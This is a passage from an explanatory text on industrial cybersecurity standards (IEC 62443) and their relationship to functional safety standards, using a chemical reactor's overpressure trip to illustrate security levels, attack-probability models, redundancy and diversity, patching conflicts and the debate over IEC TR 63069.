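Next, the owner divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with common security needs. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones and has its own security requirements. If the worst-case risk is more than the owner will tolerate, a team assesses threats, vulnerabilities and existing defences in detail for each zone and conduit. The owner's managers must then approve the results, because the specialists who assess the risk usually have no authority to accept what remains of it.

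Zones limit how far an intruder can get. Someone who takes over an office computer should still have to cross one guarded boundary to reach the control system and another to reach the safety trip. The standard therefore separates business systems from control systems, and safety equipment from other control equipment. If an owner cannot separate the safety equipment, the whole zone containing it counts as safety-related.

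Seven foundational requirements organise the technical demands on systems and components.

| Foundational requirement | Example for the shutdown computer |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Engineers log in under their own names |
| Use control | Operators can read the pressure limit but not change it |
| System integrity | An altered program sets off an alarm |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the stored passwords |
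| Restricted data flow | Office computers cannot send it messages |
| Timely response to events | Staff can see and investigate repeated failed logins |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic does not stop the trip |

Office security usually puts confidentiality first. ISAGCA gives the order for control systems as safety, integrity, availability and confidentiality.

Ordinary office security measures can also be dangerous in a plant. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible for email, but it could shut out an operator during an emergency. Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), says that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, and notes that office measures, as companies often deploy them, can cause such a loss. Essential functions include safety functions, control of the process, and the operators'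 ability to see and direct it.

### Four levels of attacker

The series grades protection by the attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
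| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Level 1 covers mistakes, such as an operator opening the wrong screen and changing a setting, and assumes no attacker. Level 2 would cover an extortionist with downloaded tools. Level 3 assumes an attacker who knows how industrial controllers work, and level 4 assumes one with the same knowledge, far more resources and a strong reason to persist.

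Requirements accumulate as the level rises. At level 1, a system must identify and authenticate its human users, though several people may share an account. Level 2 requires it to identify each user individually. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token, for anyone who connects through an untrusted network, and level 4 requires the second proof on every network.

Real attackers do not always fit the scale, in which skill, resources and motivation rise together. A dismissed technician who still has a working password may know the plant thoroughly and be very angry, but have no money or special tools. This technician matches level 2 on resources, level 3 on skills and level 4 on motivation, so the owner has to decide which of these matters most.

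A security level also has no probability attached to it. A safety integrity level (SIL) sets a target limit on how often a safety function may fail, but security level 3 gives no figure for how often a level 3 attacker will succeed.

The series uses the same scale in three ways:

- The target level is the protection that the owner decides a zone or conduit needs.
- The capability level is what a product or system can provide if people integrate and configure it properly.
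- The achieved level is what the installed system actually provides.

A shutdown computer with a capability level of 3 will not achieve level 3 if it still has its default password. If the achieved level is below the target, LMU's teaching notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), advise upgrading the system or adding compensating controls. For an old controller that cannot check passwords, those controls might be a locked cabinet and a network guard in front of it.

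Each type of level can be written as a list of seven numbers, one per foundational requirement. The trip might need level 3 for integrity but only level 1 for confidentiality, since an outsider who reads the current pressure does little harm.

### The overpressure trip as a security problem

The trip's sensor, computer and valve form one safety zone. Three conduits lead into it. The first connects the engineering workstation, which engineers use to set the pressure limit. The second links the trip to the plant's control system so that operators can see its readings. The third connects a maintenance laptop, which a technician plugs in during the yearly proof test and then takes to other sites.

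The main threat is still an intruder who raises the pressure limit, and the intruder could do this through any of the conduits. They could steal an engineer's password, send a forged command over the link, or infect the laptop at another site and wait for the technician to bring it in.

The company now has to choose a target security level. Level 2 would cover an extortionist with generic tools, but changing a limit without alerting anybody requires knowledge of the controller. Attackers with that kind of knowledge exist. In 2017, malware called TRITON reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Since a successful attack could kill someone, suppose the company chooses level 3 for everything except confidentiality. It might choose a lower level if it trusts the mechanical relief valve, which has no computer to break into, but residue can clog that valve, so there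 is reason for caution. Another company could reasonably choose level 2 or 4, because the standard has no formula for deriving a level from one probable death.

The team can then write a requirement for each conduit:

1. For the workstation, engineers must log in individually, with a second proof of identity if they connect from outside, and the computer must reject a new limit unless someone has turned a key on its cabinet.
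2. For the control system link, the boundary must let readings out and block all incoming commands. The trip must still work if the link fails or floods with traffic.
3. For the laptop, the technician must have it checked before connecting it. After the visit, the program and limit in the shutdown computer must match an approved copy before the trip returns to service.

Using a key is the company's own choice, since Part 3-3 specifies the functions a system needs and leaves the design to suppliers and integrators. At level 4, the system would also have to support dual approval, so that changing the limit takes two people.

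The laptop requirement protects the approved limit even if the designers approved the wrong one.

### Practices that safety work lacks

In a penetration test, the company hires people to attack its own system. The testers look for weaknesses the designers missed, unlike the annual proof test, which repeats a known check. They might find that the workstation accepts an old password, use it to reach the shutdown computer, and then try to change the limit. They often work on a replica or during a shutdown, because even a routine network scan can crash an old controller. If they fail, the company learns that this team found no way in with the time and tools it had, which may be weak evidence that a better team with six months would also fail.

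Vulnerability disclosure is a way of dealing with flaws that outsiders find. A researcher who discovers that the controller accepts forged commands normally tells the supplier privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes the details. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that suppliers cannot delay indefinitely. Safety engineers also issue public warnings about defective parts, but those warnings do not make more parts fail. Publishing a security flaw helps attackers as well as owners, so the timing matters much more. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

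A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, and its release puts pressure on everyone who has not installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what was wrong. WannaCry spread in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. Part 3-3 assumes that owners run a patching programme. But control systems can last more than twenty years, and IEC (2024) accepts that owners cannot patch software whose supplier no longer supports it. They need other protections instead, such as stricter limits on what can connect. (Patching a safety system can also mean having its safety approval renewed.)

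### What changed from 2024 to 2026

The most important revision was to Part 2-1, which covers the owner's security programme. In the second edition, published in August 2024, IEC reorganised the requirements, removed those that duplicated general information security management, and added a maturity model for judging how well owners meet them.

Most of the other publications were additions to the series. In January 2025, IEC (2025) issued Part 6-2, a method for evaluating components against the technical requirements in Part 4-2. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), published in March as Part 2-2, explains how owners can combine technical, physical and procedural measures into one protection scheme. ISA (2025) announced its own version of that guidance in December. In the same month, IEC (2025) published Part 1-6, which gives guidance on industrial equipment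 connected to the internet.

The two parts for suppliers are still changing. The comment period on a second edition of Part 4-1, which covers the development life cycle, closed in December 2025. European standards bodies are also amending both parts to fit the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026) is the draft amendment to Part 4-1. The amendment on components, CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), completed its enquiry stage in June 2026 but has not yet been published.

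The current edition of Part 3-2 dates from 2020, and that of Part 3-3, which sets the system requirements for each security level, dates from 2013. Eric Cosman, co-chair of the ISA committee, writes in ISAGCA's *Status of the 62443 Standards* that second editions of the main parts are in preparation. His list of unfinished work includes making terms consistent across the series and working out how security levels relate to maturity levels.

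### Do the scores predict anything?

Critics object that security levels and threat scores are expert judgements that hardly anyone has checked against what later happened. The standard gives this objection some support, because it allows owners to determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively" and mentions factors such as the attacker's motivation and the target's attractiveness. Two competent teams could disagree about both factors, and the method provides no way to tell which team is right.

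Teams often combine likelihood and consequence in a risk matrix, which can hide large differences between risks. Suppose one cell covers events with a yearly probability between 1% and 10% and a loss between $1 million and $10 million. An event with a 9% probability and a $9 million loss has an expected cost of $810,000 a year. One with a 1.1% probability and a $1.1 million loss has an expected cost of about $12,000 a year. The first is 67 times as costly, but both get the same score. Part 3-2 includes example matrices of several sizes, so the score also depends on which matrix the owner picks.

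The committee planned a Part 1-3 that would derive quantitative metrics from the requirements. Industrial Cyber's *ISA99 committee updates community on activities and plans for ISA/IEC-62443 standards* reported that a draft had gone out for comment and was being revised, but ISAGCA still listed the part as unreleased in June 2025.

Defenders of the scale reply that judging the attacker is better than inventing a probability, and that a shared scale is useful even if it predicts nothing. A chemical company can ask for a controller with capability level 3, suppliers can compete to provide one, and an independent laboratory can check the claim. IEC designed the 2025 evaluation method to make such checks repeatable. Inspection now extends to control systems in working plants, under a scheme described in ISASecure's *ACSSA-100* (2026).

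This is a good defence of the levels as specifications. But repeatability means that two laboratories will agree on whether a controller has the required features, not that those features stop attackers. Testing whether they do would require comparing intrusions at plants with different achieved levels. That would be difficult because many intrusions go unnoticed or unreported, and because the owners who choose level 4 are often the ones capable attackers most want to reach. Level 4 plants might therefore suffer more intrusions than level 2 plants even if their defences were much better.

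Some security scores can be validated. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a published software flaw within the next 30 days, and its developers test those estimates against observed attacks. They have data on thousands of flaws and a steady stream of attacks, mostly on ordinary computers. Attacks on safety controllers are far too rare to validate scores this way. For the reactor, level 3 is a reasonable basis for deciding which protections to buy, but it doesn't measure how likely an intruder is to change the pressure limit.

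## Where the two ways of reasoning conflict

Safety engineering and security engineering often lead to the same design. For example, removing an unused network connection from the reactor's shutdown computer simplifies the computer and makes it harder to attack. But the two disciplines differ on whether an attack can have a probability, how much a second channel helps, how quickly to change software, and what a system should do when something seems wrong.

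### Can an attack have a probability?

To include attacks on the trip in a safety assessment, an engineer would have to estimate how often they will occur and how likely they are to succeed. HSE (2019), the British safety regulator, considers that likelihood unpredictable and concludes that companies cannot use their existing risk assessments to examine cyber risk.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to make security measurable in the way that reliability is. Reliability figures usually count failures over time, but time is a poor measure for attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which combines money, hours, skill and experience. Effort also covers cases that elapsed time would miss, such as an attacker who may practise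 for months on a different system, or a bribe, which takes almost no time but is more likely to work if it is larger.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then R(e) = P(E > e) is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. In the simplest case, each extra unit of effort has the same chance of success regardless of what the attacker has already tried. With m as the average effort needed for a breach, the formula is:

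R(e) = exp(−e/m)

If m is 100 days of skilled work, the trip has about a 90% chance of withstanding 10 days of work and a 37% chance of withstanding 100.

Littlewood and colleagues had doubts about this simple case and called their work "somewhat tentative". Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per day should fall as they use those up. But they also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might cancel out, but nobody knew. The formula also implausibly treats 1,000 people who each try for one day as equivalent to one attacker who works for 1,000 days. And attackers may invent new methods, whereas engineers can in principle list every input the trip could receive in normal use.

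The evidence is mixed on whether the times between security breaches follow an exponential distribution. In the experiment behind *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), undergraduate students attacked a distributed computer system and researchers recorded what they did. Jonsson and Olovsson, in *Security intrusion process*, divide such attacks into a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. Attackers succeed most often in the standard phase, and the times between breaches in that phase seemed to be exponentially distributed. But *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) found that a log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better. Its results also suggest that repeated intrusions into the same system take less and less time.

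Better data would not answer the objection that attackers respond to the defence. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender who ranks five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too difficult. The attacker then chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be correct, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

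Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better option, so a conventional analysis would put all the money there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker will switch to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are then:

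- protecting only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protecting against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who had claimed that judging the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from judging that of a natural hazard. Rios and Rios Insua describe Ezell and colleagues as defenders of traditional methods for estimating terrorism risk.

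Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make a more modest case for probabilities. They say that "deliberate" describes how an attack causes a failure, but does not tell the owner when the next successful attack will come. The attacker does not know all the system's weaknesses, and the owner does not know the attacker's plans, so both can use probability to express their uncertainty. They accept that past data may help to predict mass vandalism but are almost useless for a one-off attack by a hostile government. Even so, rough figures can show that one design is better than another under a wide range of assumptions.

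Brown and Cox do not reject probability either. They want defenders to model what attackers might learn and, where the probabilities remain unknown, to choose the defence whose worst case is least bad. In their example, defenders would protect against both attacks, because the worst successful attack would then kill 200,000 people instead of a million.

This seems the better rule for the reactor. Estimates of how much effort the trip can withstand may help compare designs. But the frequency of attempts depends on people who can change their minds, so the company should not add it to the valve's failure rate as if both were equally well known. Menon and Vidalis also point out that the usual formula for risk multiplies likelihood by consequence and assumes they are independent, but a more damaging attack may attract more attackers.

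### The trip under attack

The calculation for the two-channel trip gave a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. If the cooling fails dangerously once in ten years and the relief valve gets no credit, the expected number of accidental bursts per year is:

0.1 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one burst in 42,000 years. Multiplying these numbers assumes that a cooling failure does not make a trip failure more likely. An attacker who controls both the cooling and the trip can make them fail together. The vessel then bursts as often as such attacks succeed, however rarely the cooling and the trip fail by chance.

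If one attack succeeded every 1,000 years, attacks would cause more than 40 times as many bursts as accidents, and making the valve ten times more reliable would hardly change the total. The company tolerates only one burst in 20,000 years from all causes, so successful attacks would have to be rarer than about one in 38,000 years. No test or attack record could show that they are that rare.

StJohn-Green's *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* describes a similar case, in which a disgruntled employee wants to make a storage tank overflow. The employee has to compromise both the control system and the safety system, which StJohn-Green considers relatively simple for someone who knows the components and can get to them. The TRITON attackers reached safety controllers without being employees. An attack can also violate, all at once, the assumptions that StJohn-Green lists behind reliability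 calculations: the system does not change much over time, components fail independently and at random, and the people who work with the system are honest.

The attacker does not need to cause the cooling failure. If they disable both channels and leave, there is about a one in ten chance that the cooling will fail within a year, unless a technician finds the damage first. Disabling only one channel is less obvious because the trip still works, but it is then about 18 times more likely to fail. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, call this a "stealthy" attack. In the motor controller they studied, they expected routine checks to catch false messages on one channel quickly. A channel that reported normal pressures until the day of the accident would be harder to detect.

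### What a second channel is worth

Two identical channels protect against wear because their valves usually stick at different times. They offer much less protection against an intruder, because a flaw in one channel's shutdown computer is also in the other's.

How much redundancy helps against an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the 13 root servers that help computers find internet addresses. Physically attacking all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so would guessing 13 different passwords. But an attacker who found a flaw that all the servers shared could break into all 13 with little more effort than breaking into one.

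The usual remedy is diversity, meaning deliberate differences between the channels. Littlewood and Strigini show how to calculate its value with an example of two programs, A and B, that watch a network for intruders:

P(both miss an attack) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the two programs' average probabilities of missing an attack. The covariance is positive if both tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

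Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack, and each program misses 2% of one kind and 18% of the other, or 10% on average. If the programs were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. If they are weak against the same kind, 1.64% will, and if they are weak against different kinds, only 0.36% will. The difference is larger when the intruder knows their weaknesses. If the programs share a weakness, the intruder will use only that kind of attack and get past both 3.24% of the time. If they have different weaknesses, the intruder gains nothing by choosing, because either kind gets past both 0.36% of the time.

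Diversity also has a cost, because more types of equipment mean more suppliers, and an attacker may find or plant a flaw at any of them. Gashi and colleagues analysed this trade-off for a motor controller with three encrypted channels, in which any two channels can outvote the third. They assumed that some of the encryption products on the market have a fatal flaw that attackers know about and the designers do not. If 10% of a large number of products are flawed, their formulas give these probabilities:

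| Products used in the three channels | Attacker can forge commands | Attacker can read at least one channel |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 10% | 19% |
| Three | 2.8% | 27.1% |

Using two products does not help against forged commands, because one product has to serve two of the three channels, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can win the vote. Using three products reduces the risk of forgery by almost three quarters but makes a leak much more likely. If flaws are rare, using three is worthwhile when a forged command would do more than twice as much damage as a leak. If only seven products are available and three are flawed, a forged command would have to do more than eight times as much damage. If over half the products are flawed, using different products increases both risks.

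Giving each channel its own encryption key is cheaper and, in their model, does not increase the risk of a leak. An attacker who searches for keys by trial and error and accepts a 2% chance of success needs about ten times as much effort to find two keys as to find one. But an attacker who can search every possible key needs only twice as much. Separate keys therefore add a lot of protection to strong encryption but little to weak encryption.

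The reactor's trip has a similar trade-off. Either channel can stop the feed, so an intruder has to defeat both to cause a burst but only one to halt production. Suppose 10% of the shutdown computers on the market have a flaw that gives an intruder full control. With two identical computers, the intruder has a 10% chance of being able to cause a burst and the same chance of being able to halt production. With two different computers, the first chance drops to about 1% and the second rises to about 19%. Using different computers is the better choice if a burst would probably kill someone.

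The benefit disappears if both computers accept pressure limits from the same engineering workstation, because an attacker with one stolen password can then change the limits on both. A mechanical pressure switch wired directly to the valve would protect better, since nobody can change its setting over the network.

### Patching and revalidation

Security engineers want to install patches quickly because a system that never changes becomes easier to attack. Gashi and colleagues describe equipment whose encryption methods and keys are fixed for its lifetime. An attacker can record a few messages, spend five or ten years working out the key, and then return. StJohn-Green adds that a newly discovered flaw can change the risk suddenly, so companies should not rely on a fixed schedule for reassessing security.

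Safety engineers have good reasons to resist frequent patching. Every patch requires another long run of failure-free tests, which takes about a month at the strict end of SIL 2. If the supplier released a patch every month, the engineers would finish testing one version just as the next arrived. Recertification can also be expensive. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) cites a research project coordinator's statement that changing one line of aircraft software can cost millions of dollars. This figure is second-hand and comes from an industry with unusually strict rules.

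The conflict begins before the product is finished. Menon and Vidalis note that safety engineers try to minimise changes to their development tools during a project, which may give attackers years to exploit a known flaw in those tools. Even adding a program to the list of those allowed to run on the shutdown computer counts as a software change, so safety engineers have to assess its effects.

Dantas and colleagues consider it impractical to repeat the whole certification after every update. They propose revising only the affected parts of the assessment and automating much of the work. But engineers must then show which parts an update affects. Menon and Vidalis mention a similar limitation of modular safety cases. These cases assess components separately and are valid only if the components do not interfere with each other, but an intruder may be able to cause such interference.

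The company could also separate the software that must change often from the software that should stay fixed. It could keep the trip's program small and unchanged, and put a network guard in front of it that receives patches immediately. If a patch breaks the guard, operators may be unable to see the trip's readings, but the trip can still close the valve. This does not help if the flaw is in the trip itself and an intruder can reach it through the maintenance laptop. The company then has to leave a known flaw in place, install a repair that nobody has fully tested, or stop production until the tests are complete.

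### When stopping is not safe

Closing the reactor's feed valve is nearly always safe, so designers can make the trip close it whenever two sensors disagree or a message fails a check. An attacker can exploit this by sending bad messages until the plant stops, which may be all an extortionist wants. Designers could make the trip more tolerant of doubtful messages, but that would increase the risk of a burst. Frequent false shutdowns are also dangerous if they tempt operators to bypass the trip.

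An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so its flight computers have to keep it flying even if they detect a possible intrusion, perhaps with simpler controls. Gashi and colleagues observe that even for an electric motor, the safe state depends on the load. Cutting the power may be fine for a motor driving a conveyor belt but not for one holding up a weight.

Safety and security staff can disagree about how to respond to an attack. According to Menon and Vidalis, safety-critical systems typically depend on graceful degradation, losing functions gradually instead of all at once. Security staff may want to switch off an infected computer and restore a backup, or isolate it for analysis, even though other equipment depends on it. They may also let an attack continue so that they can study it or protect more valuable assets, whereas safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue.

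Access control raises the same problem. StJohn-Green describes it as a choice between failing safe and failing secure. An electric lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape from a fire, while one that stays shut keeps intruders out.

Aircraft cockpit doors show how serious this choice can be. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted reinforced doors that pilots could lock from the inside. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. An emergency code that always opened the door would have let the captain back in, but hijackers could have forced a crew member to reveal it. Europe's aviation safety agency then recommended that at least two crew members be in the cockpit at all times, which addressed the danger of a pilot alone behind a locked door without weakening the door.

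At the reactor, the company can set different access rules for actions that make the plant safer and actions that make it more dangerous. Anyone in the control room should be able to press the stop button without a password, but raising the pressure limit or bypassing the trip should require a login and a key. This makes malicious shutdowns easier, but it lets staff stop the reactor quickly in an emergency. The approach would not work for a hospital's drug pump, because too little of a drug can be as deadly as too much. Nurses may need to override the pump's access controls in an emergency, and the hospital may have to settle for recording each override and reviewing it later.

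### Other conflicts and common ground

Menon and Vidalis list common conflicts across a system's life cycle, from requirements to operation. Their list covers probability, independence, change and the safe state, as well as several narrower subjects.

| Subject | Safety engineering | Security engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Use it only if the benefit justifies the added complexity | Use it for sensitive data |
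| Timing | Keep the longest response time predictable | Sometimes add random delays so that attackers cannot infer a key |
| Artificial intelligence | Standards do not recommend it for the most critical systems | Advanced tools for detecting attacks rely on it |
| Incident reports | Share them widely | Withhold details that could help attackers |
| How far to reduce risk in Britain | As low as reasonably practicable | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures, depending on the organisation's appetite for risk |

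They caution that conflict is likely in these areas but may not arise in a particular system. For example, a delay of a few milliseconds to encrypt the trip's pressure reading hardly matters when the valve has two seconds to close.

The disciplines also have much in common. Both need an accurate record of a system's components, and both accept that no system can be completely safe or secure. Some programming errors concern both, because code that behaves unpredictably can fail on its own or give an attacker a way in.

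Safety and security engineers both use defence in depth, overlapping layers of protection so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. Safety engineers may remove the cause of a hazard, make an accident less likely and limit the damage if one happens. Security engineers also use layers to slow intruders down, which gives staff more time to notice them.

Menon and Vidalis suggest using defence in depth to resolve conflicts. If a team settles a question in favour of one discipline, it can add a layer to deal with the risk this creates for the other. For instance, a company that delays a patch until the annual shutdown can block the vulnerable network port in the meantime. Menon and Vidalis left a case study for future work. The approach depends on the layers having different weaknesses, and an attacker will look for one that they share. For example, a firewall, a login and a locked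 cabinet share a weakness if one technician has both passwords and the key.

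## Keep the disciplines separate and coordinate them

Most standards keep safety and security apart. Safety and security engineers follow separate standards and exchange results at agreed points in a project. If their requirements conflict, the two teams settle the matter together or take it to a manager responsible for both.

As more plants connected their equipment to networks, the committee that writes IEC's standards for industrial control worried that security incidents could disable safety functions. According to CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), the European edition of the resulting guidance, the committee asked whether companies should manage safety and security separately, in cooperation, or as one integrated system. The guidance, IEC TR 63069, comes closest to cooperation.

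### Reasons to keep them apart

Few people know both safety and security engineering well. A process safety engineer knows how a runaway reaction develops and how much risk reduction to credit to a relief valve, while a security engineer follows the latest flaws in operating systems and network protocols. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) recommend mixed teams for this reason in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*. Security specialists would attend hazard analysis meetings and safety specialists would help plan the network defences, but each would still do the work they trained for.

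The two disciplines also produce different kinds of evidence. A fault tree for the reactor's trip draws on known parts with known ways of failing. The security equivalent, an attack tree, shows the routes an intruder could take to reach a goal. StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that nobody can show an attack tree to be complete, because it contains only the attacks its creators imagined. If engineers merged the two trees, they could no longer defend a failure probability calculated for the whole.

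Even the two disciplines' ratings are hard to combine, because security levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) measure different things. *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* (Walkington and Sugavanam, 2019) suggests that a plant's security level could generally be higher than its SIL, since one attack can affect many systems at once. But the two scales can't be compared this way, as a security level of 3 is neither higher nor lower than a SIL of 2.

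Safety and security work also proceed at different speeds. The IEC 61508 life cycle runs mostly forwards, from concept to scrapping, while the IEC 62443 life cycle starts again after a periodic review or a security event. Kivelä, Golder and Furmans (2018), in *Towards an approach for assuring machinery safety in the IIoT-age*, see the recertification of changed safety software as a problem for connected devices, which need constant updates. The same problem is a reason to keep the threat analysis out of the safety certificate, because otherwise each new threat could require recertification.

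A merger would disrupt certification in another way. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that extensive harmonisation can invalidate activities that safety standards require. A company that adopted a merged method might then fail its safety assessment and have to wait for the committees to change the standards. Hänninen and colleagues say new editions usually appear about ten years apart.

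The team therefore added security to an existing safety process without replacing it. They tried this on a group of vehicles that carry material in an underground mine, some driven remotely from a control room on the surface. They first did a preliminary hazard analysis under the machinery safety standard IEC 62061, then widened the definition of the system to include people who might misuse it and all the interfaces they might use. The second analysis found hazards that the first had missed because they were not caused by failures. The team gave these hazards SILs and chose countermeasures from both safety and security standards. They tested their own method on one unfinished system, and they do not say how many hazards they found. The trial still suggests that a safety team working alone will miss some hazards, and that the existing safety process can handle them once someone points them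 out.

Walkington and Sugavanam, who work for the automation supplier ABB, would tie the disciplines more closely by running the two life cycles at the same time under one management system, because security features are hard to add once the design is finished. Both standards already require a company policy, competent staff and regular audits, so a company could save work by combining these. It could still keep the technical analyses separate.

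### The protected environment in IEC TR 63069

IEC TR 63069, published in May 2019, is a guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It assigns work under IEC 61508 to a "safety domain" and work under IEC 62443 to a "security domain", each with its own people and results. The two domains meet in the "security environment", which CENELEC's edition defines as the "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective".

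Safety engineers then work inside this environment. *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (Hunter, 2019) quotes the first guiding principle, under which countermeasures should protect safety functions from threats, and evaluations of safety functions "should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures".

At the reactor, the work might go as follows:

1. The security team divides the plant into zones and conduits and protects the trip with individual logins, a key and a boundary that blocks incoming commands.
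2. The safety team analyses overpressure and calculates the trip's failure probability, assuming that the program and pressure limit are the ones the designers approved.
3. Both teams bring their results to a higher-level risk assessment, which includes a trade-off analysis. They might find, for example, that the boundary also blocks a reset command that operators need after a false shutdown.
4. Once the plant is running, the security team watches for incidents and tells the safety team if the protection may have failed.

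The report recommends joint activities for each stage of the life cycle, so the teams can find conflicts before the end. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) similarly coordinates the two existing life cycles at certain stages without creating a third. StJohn-Green and Wetherill worry that readers of IEC 62859, the nuclear industry's standard for coordinating the two disciplines, could think security comes in only after the safety team has settled the system's architecture.

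TR 63069 has no second edition yet. IEC (2019) still lists the original version, and CENELEC decided in February 2026 to confirm the European version.

Safety specialists have strongly criticised the security environment. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objected before publication that safety engineers would analyse risk assuming that the environment took care of security. A later post, *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, accepts that countermeasures should be effective but says there is "a lot wrong" with assuming that they are. Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, thought the definition described a place with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety, and compared it to a "magic money tree". He wrote that everyone would like such a place, but that defining it does not help anyone build one or prove that they have it.

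Hunter, a member of the working group, replied to the critics of IEC TR 63069 in 2019, giving only his own views. Ladkin and Thomas both returned to the subject at a safety conference the following year. In *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, Ladkin (2020) called the notion of a security environment too strong and the accompanying risk analysis incomplete. In *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2020) called the report a misleading guide.

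A defender can say that every safety calculation rests on assumptions, such as that a proof test finds all the failures. But engineers can vary that assumption and see what happens to the result, as when a test that missed 10% of failures moved the single-channel trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The same can be done here. The two-channel trip has a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand in a protected environment. If q is the chance that an intruder has disabled both channels by the time the cooling fails, the overall probability of failure is:

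(1 − q) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ + q

With q at one in 1,000, this is about 1.2 × 10⁻³, which is five times the original figure and too high for SIL 3. Without credit for the relief valve, the reactor needs a risk reduction of 2,000, and q would have to be below about one in 3,800 to keep it. Leaving q out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. There is a good reason to leave it out, since nobody can measure it that precisely, but the safety team should at least record the omission.

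### Security clauses in the safety standards

The second edition of IEC 61508 says little about security. Engineers must consider malevolent or unauthorised action when they look for hazards. If they find a reasonably foreseeable security threat, "a security threats analysis should be carried out", and a vulnerability analysis should follow. Both analyses are recommended rather than required, because standards use "shall" for requirements. The standard refers readers to IEC 62443 for guidance on both.

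IEC 61511, the version for process plants, is firmer. Its 2016 edition states that a security risk assessment "shall be carried out" for the safety system. The assessment must describe the devices, the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken against the threats. The design must then provide "the necessary resilience" against the risks. The set of documents that IEC (2026) released in February still contains the 2016 text, with a 2017 amendment. StJohn-Green and Wetherill note that the standard does not say when to repeat the assessment.

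*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* compares these clauses with security problems that the London research institute Chatham House found at nuclear power plants. These included operators charging their phones from control room computers and equipment that still had its factory passwords. The chapter concludes that the clauses would not have eliminated any of the problems. IEC 61508 requires no specific protective action, and IEC 61511 requires access control without saying who should have access. A plant might give access to its security guards, who patrol in pairs so that each can watch the other, but a guard cannot necessarily see what a colleague is typing.

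Supporters of separate standards can reply that IEC 62443 covers passwords and portable devices, so the safety standards only need to refer readers to it. This is fair if companies follow the reference. But under the wording of IEC 61508, an engineer who decides that an attack is not reasonably foreseeable has no reason to consult IEC 62443.

The third edition will keep this division of labour. In the 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC limits the security requirements to hazard and risk analysis, though it calls protective measures "essential" in all relevant phases of the life cycle if an assessment finds a foreseeable cybersecurity risk. IEC leaves the measures themselves to IEC 62443 and other security standards. It refers readers to TR 63069 for coordination, so the disputed security environment will become more prominent.

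The revision is nearly finished. The final text of Part 2, which covers hardware, reached IEC by the end of May 2026. The last vote on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, about 17 years after the last one (*Standards Development*).

### Paired standards for cars and machines

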